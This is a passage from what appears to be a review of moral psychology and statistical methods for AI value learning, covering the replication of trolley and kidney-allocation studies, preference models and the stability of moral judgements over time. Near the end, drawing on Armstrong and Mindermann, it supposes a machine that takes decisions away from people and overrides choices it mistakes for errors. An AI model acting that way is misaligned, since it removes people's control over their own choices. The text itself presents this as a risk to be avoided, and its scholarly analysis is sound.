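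The effects that held up mostly come from changing who did it in the story, what they knew, or whether the victim's death was a means or a side effect. The effects that failed come from changing the judge's surroundings or state of mind, and those that depend on what kind of person is judging tended to shrink. This is mostly good news for anyone collecting training data, because it suggests that answers will not be distorted much by whether participants have just washed their hands or are sitting at an untidy desk.

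Two more findings replicated well and matter for how a machine gathers evidence. People overestimate how many others would choose as they do. Those who picked one option in a story about a supermarket estimated that 69 per cent of people would pick it, while those who picked the other option estimated that 43 per cent would pick the first. When people are asked what their community values, their answers will therefore partly reflect their own opinions. People also infer too much about what others believe from what they do. Even when told that a student had been assigned to write an essay for or against the death penalty, they inferred that the student believed the assigned position. An inverse reinforcement learning system that ignores the constraints on people's choices makes the same mistake, and a system that learns from how people explain each other's behaviour may learn to make it too.

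### The same dilemma in 42 countries

The trolley cases are the best-tested finding in moral psychology, and they show that a result can hold everywhere without giving a designer a usable number. Besides the lever and bridge cases, Awad and colleagues used a loop case, in which the side track curves back towards the five people and the trolley stops only because it hits a man on it. Averaged over countries, 81 per cent of respondents would divert the trolley in the lever case, 72 per cent would divert it in the loop case, and 51 per cent would push the man off the bridge.

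This order was the same in every country, but the percentages are much less stable. In Klein and colleagues' study, 17 per cent of participants thought it permissible to push the man, compared with 11 per cent in the original study. The wording differed, since Awad and colleagues asked what the man on the bridge *should* do. The participants differed too. Of the roughly 20,000 who gave Awad and colleagues details about themselves, three-quarters were men and three-quarters were under 32. If a machine inferred from Awad and colleagues' data that half of humanity would push the man, and from Klein and colleagues' data that one in six would, it would have learned mostly about the studies' websites and questionnaires.

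Awad and colleagues also found that people accepted sacrifice more readily in countries where relational mobility is high, meaning that it is easy to leave old friends and find new ones. Across 23 countries, the correlation was 0.67 for pulling the lever and 0.64 for pushing the man. Earlier studies had found that people distrust those who would sacrifice one person to save five. Awad and colleagues suggest that this distrust harms a person more where a lost friend is hard to replace, so people there avoid expressing the opinion or stop holding it. If they are only avoiding an awkward answer, a value learner should not treat the answer they give as their value. The pattern depends heavily on six Asian countries, so it needs to be replicated.

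Klein and colleagues found little difference in effect sizes between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and the rest. Effect size depended far more on which effect they tested than on where they tested it. One of the original studies had found that Japanese students were less inclined than Americans to infer a writer's beliefs from an assigned essay. In the replication, this tendency was equally strong in both groups of societies.

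This is reassuring about students, but the average participant was 22 or 23 years old and had internet access, and only six of the 125 samples came from sub-Saharan Africa. Research in small-scale societies has found much larger differences. Most people think an accidental wrong is less bad than a deliberate one, but Awad and colleagues note that the distinction matters less in some cultures and disappears in some small-scale societies. Few designers would think to question the assumption that intentions matter, and they would find no reason to in a survey of undergraduates in 36 countries.

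### Equal scores can hide different values

Comparing countries is harder still with questionnaires, because the same answer may not mean the same thing in both places. Take an item from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how far they agree that all children need to learn respect for authority. A simple model of the answer is

answer = τ + λ × (how much the person values authority) + random error.

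Here λ, the loading, is how strongly the value affects the answer, and τ, the intercept, is the answer someone would give without holding the value at all. Suppose λ is 1 in two countries, but τ is 1 in the first and 2 in the second, perhaps because schools in the second teach everyone to agree with the sentence. If the average answer is 4 in both, people in the first country value authority at 3 on average and those in the second at 2. A machine that compared the raw scores would treat the two countries as valuing authority equally.

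Measurement invariance means that a questionnaire works the same way in each group. Researchers usually test it in stages, checking whether the same items belong together in every country, then whether the loadings match, and then whether the intercepts do. If only the first holds, the countries share only the same broad structure of moral concerns. If the loadings also match, researchers can compare relationships, such as whether religiosity is more strongly linked to valuing purity in one country than in another. To compare the countries' averages, they need the intercepts to match as well.

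The Moral Foundations Questionnaire does not do well on these tests. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) examined the short form in 30 societies. They found the same five groups of items in Western and non-Western samples, but the loadings differed, so the questionnaire passed only the first stage. Iurino and Saucier (2020), however, found that the five-part structure itself fitted poorly across 27 countries. The problem can also arise within one country. Davis and colleagues reported in 2016 that the link between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and purity was weaker among Black Americans than among white Americans. The current version of the questionnaire was developed partly in response to such problems.

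Even a questionnaire that passes every stage can mislead. If politeness leads people in one country to add a point to every answer, the items will still fit together just as well, but people there will appear to care more about everything. Including some items where agreement means caring *less* would help to expose this bias. So would observing behaviour, though behaviour can also be hard to interpret, as with the Hadza's low offers. Replicating the study with the same questionnaire wouldn't help, because the bias would recur each time.

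### What can bear weight in a design

A designer can safely build in the distinctions that people draw within a story. A value learner should be able to represent whether someone acted knowingly, whether a death was a means or a side effect, and whether the person responsible was an adult or a baby. If it can't represent these distinctions, it can't learn how people use them, however much data it has. It should start with a wide prior over how much each distinction counts and learn the weights from the people it will serve. For intentions, the prior should allow a weight near zero.

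The order in which people rank the trolley cases is a good test of a finished system. If a model trained on human judgements predicts that people would rather push the man than pull the lever, something has gone wrong in the training, whichever country the data came from. The percentages can't be used as a target in the same way.

Country averages on moral questionnaires should not be used to set anyone's defaults until researchers have shown that the intercepts match across countries, and a user's politics should barely change those defaults. Effects of disgust and cleanliness can be left out. Findings that have never been tested in a large replication should be given roughly the 45 to 77 per cent confidence from the calculation. That may be enough for a prior that later data can correct, but it is far too low for a definition of human values. Much of the evidence for resource-rational contractualism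 has not had a large replication, including the experiments on Hank's neighbour and the fishing hook, though these have the advantage of working by changing the story.

None of the large projects has tested the findings that Sarma and colleagues most wanted to check. These include the results of Panksepp's animal experiments, which no laboratory can repeat in a half-hour online study. Anyone who revives the linchpin project should probably start with these findings.

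## Fitting a model of values to choices

A designer with trustworthy data still has only a list of cases that people have judged. The machine will have to handle other cases, so the designer needs a rule that reproduces the known judgements and extends to new cases.

### From choices to weights

For pairwise comparisons, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a score, and the further one score is above the other, the more likely people are to choose that option. In the larger kidney survey by Keswani and colleagues, a patient's score is a weighted sum of features such as years on the waiting list. For patients A and B,

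ln [P(A) / P(B)] = Σ βₖ(Aₖ − Bₖ).

Aₖ and Bₖ are the two patients' values on feature *k*, and βₖ is the weight the participant gives that feature. The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A, which is zero when the participant is equally likely to choose A or B.

Suppose a participant's weights are 0.10 for each year of life gained and 0.4 for each dependant. Patient A would gain ten more years than patient B but has one fewer dependant. The log-odds of the participant choosing A are 10 × 0.10 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.6, so the odds are e^0.6, or about 1.8 to 1, which is a 65 per cent chance.

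Researchers don't know the weights in advance, so they estimate them from the participant's answers. Logistic regression, a standard method, finds the weights that make those answers most probable. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers in each session.

The ratio between two weights is easier to interpret than their size. In the example, one dependant counts as much as four years of life. If both weights doubled, that ratio would stay the same, but the log-odds would rise to 1.2 and the chance of choosing A to 77 per cent. The participant might care twice as much about both features, or might answer more consistently. The choices look the same either way, so a machine that compares two people's weights may wrongly treat greater consistency as stronger concern.

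The model also assumes that a fourth child adds as much to a patient's score as the first. To represent participants who care only whether a patient has any children, the designer would have to anticipate that view and add a separate feature for it.

### Learning a person and a group together

Even 60 answers are not many for estimating eight weights, and most users of an AI system would not answer that many questions. A hierarchical Bayesian model compensates by also using other people's answers. It assumes that individuals' weights vary around a group average, and estimates the individual weights and the average together.

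For example, suppose the weight on a dependant averages 0.4 in some group, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between people. A new participant's few answers suggest a weight of 1.0, but with a standard error of 0.4. The model combines the two figures and trusts the more certain one more:

(0.4/0.2² + 1.0/0.4²) / (1/0.2² + 1/0.4²) = 0.52.

With about sixteen times as many answers, the standard error would fall to 0.1 and the estimate would rise to 0.88. The group average therefore has a large effect on the estimate for someone who has given few answers and a much smaller one for someone who has given many.

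Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, use this kind of model to explain how children might learn morality from watching a few adults. In their theory, the utility of person *i* combines that person's own welfare, Rᵢ, with the welfare of others:

Uᵢ = (1 − γᵢ)Rᵢ + γᵢ Σ αᵢⱼRⱼ.

Here γᵢ is how much the person cares about others in general, and αᵢⱼ is how much they care about person *j* in particular. Because there are too many pairs of people to learn a separate α for each, the theory builds each α mostly by adding up weights for the relationships between the two people, such as being family, belonging to the same group, having done each other favours, or just both being human. If a man's weights are 0.4 for family, 0.2 for his group and 0.1 for everyone, his brother gets 0.7 and a foreigner he has never met gets 0.1. He would help the foreigner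 instead of his brother only if the foreigner stood to gain more than seven times as much. A machine that had learned these weights could also estimate how he would treat a cousin it had no data on.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the idea on 20 simulated people in two groups. The learner mostly saw decisions by its own relative and group. It quickly worked out their weights but remained unsure about the other group's. This tests the method more than the theory, because the simulated people chose by exactly the rule the learner assumed. The rule also doesn't allow negative weights on other people, so it can't represent someone who wants a rival to suffer.

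*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied a similar model to real people's choices in the Moral Machine. It represented the game's characters and traffic signals with 18 features, so that a choice about a female doctor also gave evidence about how the player valued women and doctors. The model learned from each player's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Its predictions kept improving as the number of players rose from 4 to 128. A version that treated players as unrelated did not improve, because it could not learn about one player from the others.

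Players also took longer to answer when the model gave the two options nearly equal probability. The model did not use response times, so this is some independent evidence that it identified which dilemmas people find hard.

A hierarchical model depends on someone choosing the groups. If a designer put Northtown and Southtown, the towns that disagreed about kidneys, into one group, the model would pull its estimates of everyone's values towards an indifference that hardly anyone feels, especially for the people who had answered the fewest questions. Even a correct group average describes only what people value, not how an AI should combine the models of different people.

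The weights can also change. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that people adopt the values of those they care about and adjust their principles to fit their feelings about particular people. Someone who befriends a member of a group they used to ignore may come to value the whole group more. A fitted model therefore describes a person's values at one point in time, and Keswani and colleagues found that some participants' models changed even between sessions a few days apart.

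### Which errors are worth fixing?

When a simple model predicts an answer wrongly, the model may be missing something about human values, or the answer may be random noise. Scientific regret minimization is a method for telling these apart. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, first train a neural network to predict people's choices as accurately as possible, without requiring it to make psychological sense. They then compare the simple model's predictions with the network's instead of with the raw data, and correct the errors that the network doesn't make.

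The reason is that raw errors include noise. Write f(x) for people's true tendency in dilemma *x*, g(x) for the simple model's prediction, and *y* for the observed answers. If the noise has variance σ², the average squared error is

E[(y − g(x))²] = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] + σ².

Only the first term on the right can be fixed. A network trained on enough data approximates f(x) better than the individual observations do, because it pools information from similar dilemmas. With too little data, it does worse. Agrawal and colleagues therefore wait until the network predicts better than the simple model before using it to identify that model's errors.

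They applied the method to about 15 million Moral Machine decisions about which pedestrians to save. Their starting model gave every type of character a value and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. Its biggest error seemed to be in a dilemma where the car could hit either four people or a dog and three cats. The starting model predicted that 12 per cent of players would choose to kill the people, but more than 99 per cent of 649 players did. The network predicted 17 per cent. In 44 similar dilemmas, the figure was between 11 and 26 per cent, so the starting model's prediction was probably about right.

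Random variation among 649 people would shift the result by only a few percentage points, so chance can't explain the result for this dilemma, which Agrawal and colleagues call noisy. A recording fault or a burst of automated answers seems more likely. The network was still useful here, since trying to fix the model's largest raw error would have meant explaining a glitch.

The errors the network did identify were more informative. In one dilemma, the car was heading for a person crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal crossing legally. The simple model predicted that 70 per cent of players would let the person die, but only 30 per cent did. In the model, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between a person and an animal. Players seemed to follow a rule that people come before animals, regardless of who is crossing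 legally. Agrawal and colleagues added that rule to the model, then looked for the next avoidable error, and repeated the process four times.

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0 per cent |
| Values of the characters only | 71.9 per cent |
| Values and penalties together | 75.6 per cent |
| The same after four rounds of improvement | 76.8 per cent |
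| Neural network | 76.8 per cent |
| Always predicting the majority's answer to that dilemma | 80.4 per cent |

The improvement looks small because the original model was already right about most dilemmas. But it was badly wrong about some, and a machine that relied on it could have run over a pedestrian to spare a cat. The last row shows the best that any model can do if it ignores who is answering. A hierarchical model could in principle do better, because it can learn that a particular player usually disagrees with the majority.

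The process also suggested three new effects, which Agrawal and colleagues tested in preregistered experiments with about 2,000 people. When the choice was between a person and a dog, participants saved criminals 11 to 28 percentage points less often than other people. They were more forgiving of an illegal crossing by a child alone than by a child with an adult, in three of the four comparisons where the researchers expected this. When there was no crossing signal and the car was heading for a character that players tended to value less, such as a man rather than a woman, participants treated him almost as if he were crossing illegally. They gave women and athletes more benefit of the doubt. A value learner that predicts people well will therefore learn some of their prejudices.

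Other researchers have since used the method outside morality. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes how Kuperwajs and colleagues trained networks on 82.8 million moves in the game 4-in-a-row and found systematic faults in a model of how people plan. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) automated the whole process in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, using Centaur, an AI model of human cognition, to find the gaps in a simple model and a reasoning model to propose revisions. On a task in which people chose between options with several attributes, the resulting models predicted choices as well as the noise in the answers allowed, and people could still understand the models.

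Automation saves work but removes a human check. Agrawal and colleagues wanted a person to name each new feature, partly to avoid adding patterns that came from how the data were collected. They mention a network meant to diagnose patients from medical scans that had learned to use details specific to each hospital.

### Learning from a shared kitchen

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira et al., 2025) used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to fit values to the behaviour of 300 people in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. They played an online game in which two chefs make onion soup in separate kitchens. The player's onions were near the stove, and the other chef's were far away. Players could pass onions across a small bridge, but this took time they could have spent on their own soup.

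In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues then trained one model on each group. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the model trained on Latino players and 0.08 in the one trained on White players. The models kept these values in six new kitchen layouts without further training, and sharing was always worth more in the model trained on Latino players.

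The researchers also applied the values to a different problem, in which a simulated agent with a salary can give money to a poorer one. The agent with the Latino group's values donated more often. This result follows largely from the researchers' decision, made by hand, to treat an onion in the other kitchen as equivalent to money in the other agent's account. Nobody asked the human players to donate money, and Oliveira and colleagues suggest doing so as the next test. They also mention that Maasai men play an economic game differently when the researcher describes it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, much as the Orma recognised *harambee*.

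Calling these the values of two cultures is also problematic. The averages differed by only about 0.4 standard deviations, so the groups overlapped heavily, and the difference was statistically significant only in the first round. About 78 per cent of the White players were women, compared with 52 per cent of the Latino players, and Oliveira and colleagues report that gender and politics may also have influenced sharing. Players whom the other chef had helped in the second round then shared about twice as much as before. A machine would probably learn more about a new person from how others have just treated them than from their ethnicity.

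### The same action in different contexts

A model needs more than one weight for an action such as killing if people support it in some situations and condemn it in others. Morlat and colleagues, who collected the verdicts on the farmer and the stranger, built a system that uses people's judgements to distinguish these situations. They wrote 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six actions, including stealing, euthanasia and lying to comfort someone. For each action, the system groups scenarios that received similar proportions of blame, support and neutral answers.

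The system measures similarity with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of proportions match and grows as they differ. The group closest to the farmer's scenario averaged 8 per cent blame, 33 per cent neutral and 59 per cent support. The scenario had the same share of support but more blame. The divergence is about 0.06, below the system's threshold of 0.12, so the scenario joins that group. If no group had been close enough, the system would have started a new one.

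For a scenario that nobody has judged, the system uses a language model to list the scenario's features, such as whether a patient gave explicit consent. It then assigns the scenario to the group that best fits those features and predicts that group's typical verdict. These predictions matched the most common human answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent when Morlat and colleagues asked the same language models directly.

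Random guessing among three answers would be right about a third of the time, so doubling the score is less impressive than it sounds. The language models were also fairly small, and their direct results depended heavily on the prompt, with one model's score ranging from 41 to 64 per cent. Current frontier models might do much better without the extra machinery.

The system's main advantage is that a person can inspect the features and find mistakes. In the farmer's case, the list includes "armed attacker", although the only weapon the scenario mentions is the farmer's. If the label refers to the stranger, the language model added the fact that would most obviously excuse the shooting.

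### Three explanations for the same behaviour

Any of these models might predict people's choices perfectly and still be wrong about what those people value. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of the problem with the smoker.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, which measures how good each action is, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. To make the machine's task as easy as possible, they suppose it is given what the person would do in every situation and only has to work out which reward function and planner produced that behaviour.

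At least three simple explanations always fit. For someone who smokes at every opportunity, they are:

| Explanation | Value of smoking | Value of not smoking | How the person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest value |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest value |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule: smoke |

The same thing happens in the kidney example. Reversing both weights, to −0.10 and −0.4, gives a participant who wants patients to die sooner and to have fewer dependants. If this participant also tends to choose the option they like less, the two reversals cancel out and the chance of choosing patient A is still 65 per cent. As with the smoker, more data will not help distinguish the two versions, and neither will response times, since a decision that is close in one version is close in the other.

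When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Running the planner on the reward function always reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. All three explanations in the table come close to that minimum. The rational one, for instance, needs only the program for the behaviour plus a line that gives one point for doing whatever the program does.

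A realistic explanation is probably longer because it has to specify the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and mistakes would need many details like this. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic explanation is longer but don't prove it. Even if it were the shortest, its exact opposite would need only a couple of extra minus signs, so simplicity would hardly favour the explanation that a person loves their children over the explanation that they hate them and always fail to act on it.

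One objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol, but only if they already knew the true explanation. Penalising slow programs doesn't solve the problem either.

If a machine assumes nothing about how people decide, then for any course of action it takes, some possible reward function makes that action at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could make. Predicting choices more accurately does not reduce this potential harm. The neural network that predicted 76.8 per cent of Moral Machine choices provides no more evidence than the simple model about whether players meant what they chose.

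### What evidence about mistakes can add

People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A value learner needs some normative assumptions too.

The models in this section already make some assumptions about people's choices and values. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people tend to choose the option they value more, which rules out an anti-rational participant who tends to choose what they value less. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also assume that nobody gives another person's welfare a negative weight. But a model that treats all errors as random will count a systematic mistake as a value. For example, it would infer that a daily smoker wants to smoke, even if smoking goes against their values.

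Psychological experiments can help measure a bias by varying something that should make no difference. Keswani and colleagues randomly varied which patient appeared on the left of the screen. If a participant chose the left-hand patient 55 per cent of the time when the two were otherwise equally appealing, a designer could add 0.2 to the log-odds of choosing the left-hand patient, fit the other weights, and remove the 0.2 before the machine made decisions. The same approach could work for the effect of social security numbers on prices, though the size of the bias varies between people and between goods.

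The data show only that position affects choices. The designer adds the judgement that it shouldn't, and that the 0.2 is therefore a mistake. Nobody is likely to object in this case, but the smoker's is harder, even if he books a place at a clinic and then lights a cigarette outside. Research on temptation can predict when his plan will fail, but it can't establish that the plan expresses his values and the cigarette doesn't. Similarly, the experiment doesn't show whether the participants who saved dogs instead of criminals were prejudiced or held a considered view about who deserves to be saved.

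People give inconsistent answers when asked what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. In another, from 1974, participants disagreed about which choice in a gambling problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Shared assumptions can also be wrong, as when people infer that a student believes what they wrote in an assigned essay.

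Evidence about how a person reached a decision might sometimes show which values lay behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. She calls in either case, but we could tell which explanation is right if we could see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner. Seeing this in a human brain requires knowing what its signals mean, which is difficult.

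These assumptions matter more once a machine can act on them. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a machine that maximises the inferred reward of an irrational person can increase that reward by taking decisions away from the person. If it has mistaken a value for an error, it will override choices the person cares about. A safer machine would treat evidence of a mistake as a reason to ask. It could ask the smoker whether he wants help to quit. His answer would be more behaviour to interpret, but if the machine had guessed wrong, he would only have to say no.

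## Checking whether a person's judgements are stable over time

If a machine asks a smoker whether he wants help to quit, he may give one answer after a coughing fit and another after a good dinner. Survey answers can vary in the same way. Someone who chooses patient A for a kidney may be expressing a lasting value, or may be in an odd mood or have clicked on the wrong patient. Someone who thinks both patients have an equal claim still has to pick one, so their choice may be arbitrary. The Bradley-Terry model allows for some randomness in choices, but a single answer to a case isn't enough to estimate how much. The simplest way to find out is to ask the same person about the same case again.

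### Ten answers to the same case

In November 2025, Keswani and colleagues reported the larger kidney survey, the most detailed study of this kind. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Six pairs came up twice in every session, so anyone who finished all five judged each of them ten times. The researchers shuffled the features and the patients' positions each time to make the repeats harder to recognise.

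Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. These were probably the more careful participants, so the public may be less consistent than they were.

The repeated cases varied in difficulty. In an easy one, patient A would gain five more years of life than patient B, but B had the advantage on the other seven features, including more dependants and no violent crimes. In a hard one, each patient had the advantage on four features.

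Response stability is the share of times a person gives their most frequent answer to a case. Someone who chooses patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5, but someone who answered by coin toss would average about 0.62 over ten showings, because the tosses usually wouldn't split evenly. Over six showings, the average would be about 0.66, so participants who left after three sessions would look slightly more consistent than equally erratic ones who stayed.

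On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Someone answering by coin toss would do so 34 to 38 per cent of the time, so 20 per cent is more than half the rate expected by chance. People who used more features were less consistent, and so were people who took longer to answer.

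An earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers, *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), found a similar result. Participants judged simple or more complicated kidney cases in ten sessions over two weeks, and changed their answers to controversial cases about 10 to 18 per cent of the time.

### Has the person's way of deciding changed?

Six repeated cases say little about whether someone has started to weigh the features differently. To measure this, Keswani and colleagues took the models they had fitted to a person's separate sessions and compared their predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. Two models will agree on some pairs by luck, so model stability corrects for this:

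model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose Monday's model and Thursday's model agree on 80 per cent of pairs. If each picks patient A half the time, they would agree on 50 per cent by chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), so model stability is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, where 1 would mean they always agree. If each picked patient A 90 per cent of the time, chance agreement would be 82 per cent, and the same 80 per cent would score −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

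A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the person's values have changed. Someone with fixed values who departs from their usual choice 20 per cent of the time would give the same answer to a repeated case only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), which gives a score of 0.36 after the correction. A model fitted to 60 answers smooths out only some of this noise. This probably explains much of the strong correlation (0.65) between response stability and model stability.

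Boerstler and colleagues compared their session models with a perfectly consistent baseline. A simulated participant with fixed weights and a realistic amount of noise would be a more useful comparison, because any instability greater than the simulated participant's would be evidence of real change.

Steady noise would make two models disagree equally whether their sessions were two days or eight days apart. In the larger survey, agreement fell slightly as the gap grew (correlation −0.12). Some people probably did change how they decided, but the change over a week or so was small.

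### What instability does to predictions

Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median of each measure. On both measures, 147 people fell in the stable half and 153 in the unstable half. "Unstable" here means less stable than the typical participant. The sorting may also be imperfect, because the published formula adds up model stability across consecutive sessions without adjusting for missed ones. If the researchers applied it as printed, some people may have counted as unstable just because they left early.

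For neural networks trained on one person's answers, the error rate was about 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable group. The difference was 5 percentage points for GPT-2, an old and small language model that the researchers trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group. The paper's introduction gives these differences as "5-16%", but they are percentage points. In one analysis of networks trained only on the first session, the estimated error rate started at about 14 per cent for the most stable group and 24 per cent for the least stable, a difference of 10 percentage points, or about 75 per cent more errors.

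Better modelling can't remove all of this gap. If one person departs from their usual choice 5 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent of the time, a model that knew both people's usual choices perfectly would still be wrong about the second person 15 percentage points more often.

Errors that grow with time are more worrying for a designer than constant noise. In three of the four tests, predictions for the least stable group got worse as participants answered more questions after the training session, which constant noise wouldn't cause. An AI system trained once on these people's answers and never updated would gradually get worse at predicting them.

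### Trolley dilemmas a week later

Kidney cases might be unusually hard to judge consistently because they involve so many numbers. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) used six short dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save others. Their 288 participants rated each action from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), then rated the same actions again six to eight days later.

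About half of the ratings changed, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, so that the participant now favoured the opposite action. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, which is too large to be explained by people hovering around the middle. The reversal rate ranged from 8 per cent in the case of a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs to 20 per cent in the case of diverting poisonous gas from five workers to one. Fifty-four per cent of participants reversed at least one rating, so the reversals didn't come mostly from a few erratic people.

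The 14 per cent isn't directly comparable with the kidney figures, which measure how often someone departs from their usual answer. Someone who does so 20 per cent of the time will give two different answers 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and 6 per cent likewise becomes 11 per cent. Reversals in the dilemmas were therefore near the low end of the kidney range, though another 11 per cent of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint, an option the kidney survey didn't offer.

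Answers to questionnaires about general moral principles don't seem to be much more stable than judgements about dilemmas. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren compared dilemmas with the questionnaires for moral foundations theory and morality as cooperation, and found that all three were similarly stable.

Psychologists sometimes use a single dilemma to classify a person as utilitarian or not. According to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, about one person in seven would get a different label the following week. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of tests of moral decision-making, found no information on stability over time for an established method that scores utilitarian and rule-based tendencies separately.

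### Changing the question instead of the day

Changing the wording or order of the questions may also change people's answers. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of one such change, describing the same options by lives saved or by lives lost. If this changes someone's verdict, the values that a value learner infers from that verdict partly reflect the wording of the question.

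Most framing experiments show each version to a different group, so we cannot tell how many people the wording would sway. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve of a policy described by lives saved, and 40 of another 100 approve when it is described by lives lost. If one group of 100 had read both versions and given the same totals, anywhere from 20 to all 100 of them might have changed their answers, the maximum being 60 switching one way and 40 the other. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore showed the same people both versions for four types of framing. They concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of moral judgements.

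The type of question can matter too. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 participants and found that people could reverse their judgement of which of two actions was more moral depending on how they were asked. A designer who combines pairwise comparisons with separate ratings may therefore find that the two kinds of data imply opposite rankings, even if each is stable by itself.

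Repeating a questionnaire exactly can hide the effects of order and wording. In the dilemma study, each participant saw the cases in the same order both times. If reading about the surgeon first made someone stricter about the gas, it could have done so again a week later, and the two answers would have matched. A designer can look for these effects by varying the order and wording and recording which version each person saw. Asking experts instead of the public may not help, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite studies in which several morally irrelevant influences also affected professional philosophers.

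### Why did the answer change?

Keswani and colleagues found that participants who answered the repeated cases consistently tended to rely more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out what they cared about. The least stable participants kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave each one. They also answered faster than participants whose models were stable but whose answers were not, perhaps because they were careless.

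The evidence that the least stable participants steadily changed their weights is weaker than it looks. The researchers' measure adds up the size of every change between sessions, so it can only rise. Someone whose estimated weights varied at random would also show a steady increase, even if they ended where they started.

A third explanation is that people changed their minds after thinking about the case, as some did in the kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues. Four participants also said that more information might change their judgement.

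These explanations make different predictions, so a designer can test them.

| Possible reason for the change | What should happen later | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Random fluctuation | About half of the changed answers change back at the next showing | Repeat cases within a session, when values have had little time to change |
| Tiredness | The person considers more features again after a rest | Compare the end of one session with the start of the next |
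| Working out what matters | The simpler way of deciding lasts after a rest | Describe it to the person and ask whether they accept it |
| Reflection on a reason | The new answer lasts | Give a random half of participants an argument and see whether more of them change |

The "half" in the first row holds however consistent the person is. If someone picks patient A with probability *p* each time, the first two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The probability that the first two differ and the third matches the first is p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)², which simplifies to p(1 − p), half the probability that the first two differ.

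Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 241 of their participants a third time, so their data allow a rough version of this test. Ratings that had already reversed had about five times the odds of reversing again, compared with ratings that hadn't, and they took this as evidence that people hadn't changed their minds for reasons. Across all ratings, 12 per cent reversed between the second and third rounds. Together, these figures imply that roughly a third of the earlier reversals went back. That is closer to the half expected from random fluctuation than to zero, but quite a few changes may still have lasted at least a week.

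Other evidence suggests that reflection caused only a minority of the changes. Only 16 per cent of participants said they had changed their minds about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflective thinking barely predicted who would reverse a judgement. But people are poor at reporting why they change their minds, so an experiment that gave new arguments to some participants would be more convincing.

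A designer who must collect data now can show participants their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by and why. Participants may invent an explanation, but it can still reveal that they misread a number or lacked a fact. If a participant stands by different answers at different times, the designer still has to decide which should count, and repeating the question won't settle that.

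### Consistent mistakes

Asking the same question several times reduces random error. If a person gives their usual answer 80 per cent of the time, the majority of three answers will match it about 90 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 94 per cent. For an easy case, one answer may be enough. A single survey can also identify what most people in a large group prefer, but it will understate the size of the majority. If 90 per cent of people usually choose patient A and everyone gives the other answer 20 per cent of the time, only 74 per cent of the answers will be for A.

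Discarding participants with unstable judgements from the training data would favour people who use simple rules, even though consistency doesn't make those rules better. Someone who looks only at the number of dependants has far fewer close calls than someone who weighs all eight features, and so is less likely to change their answers.

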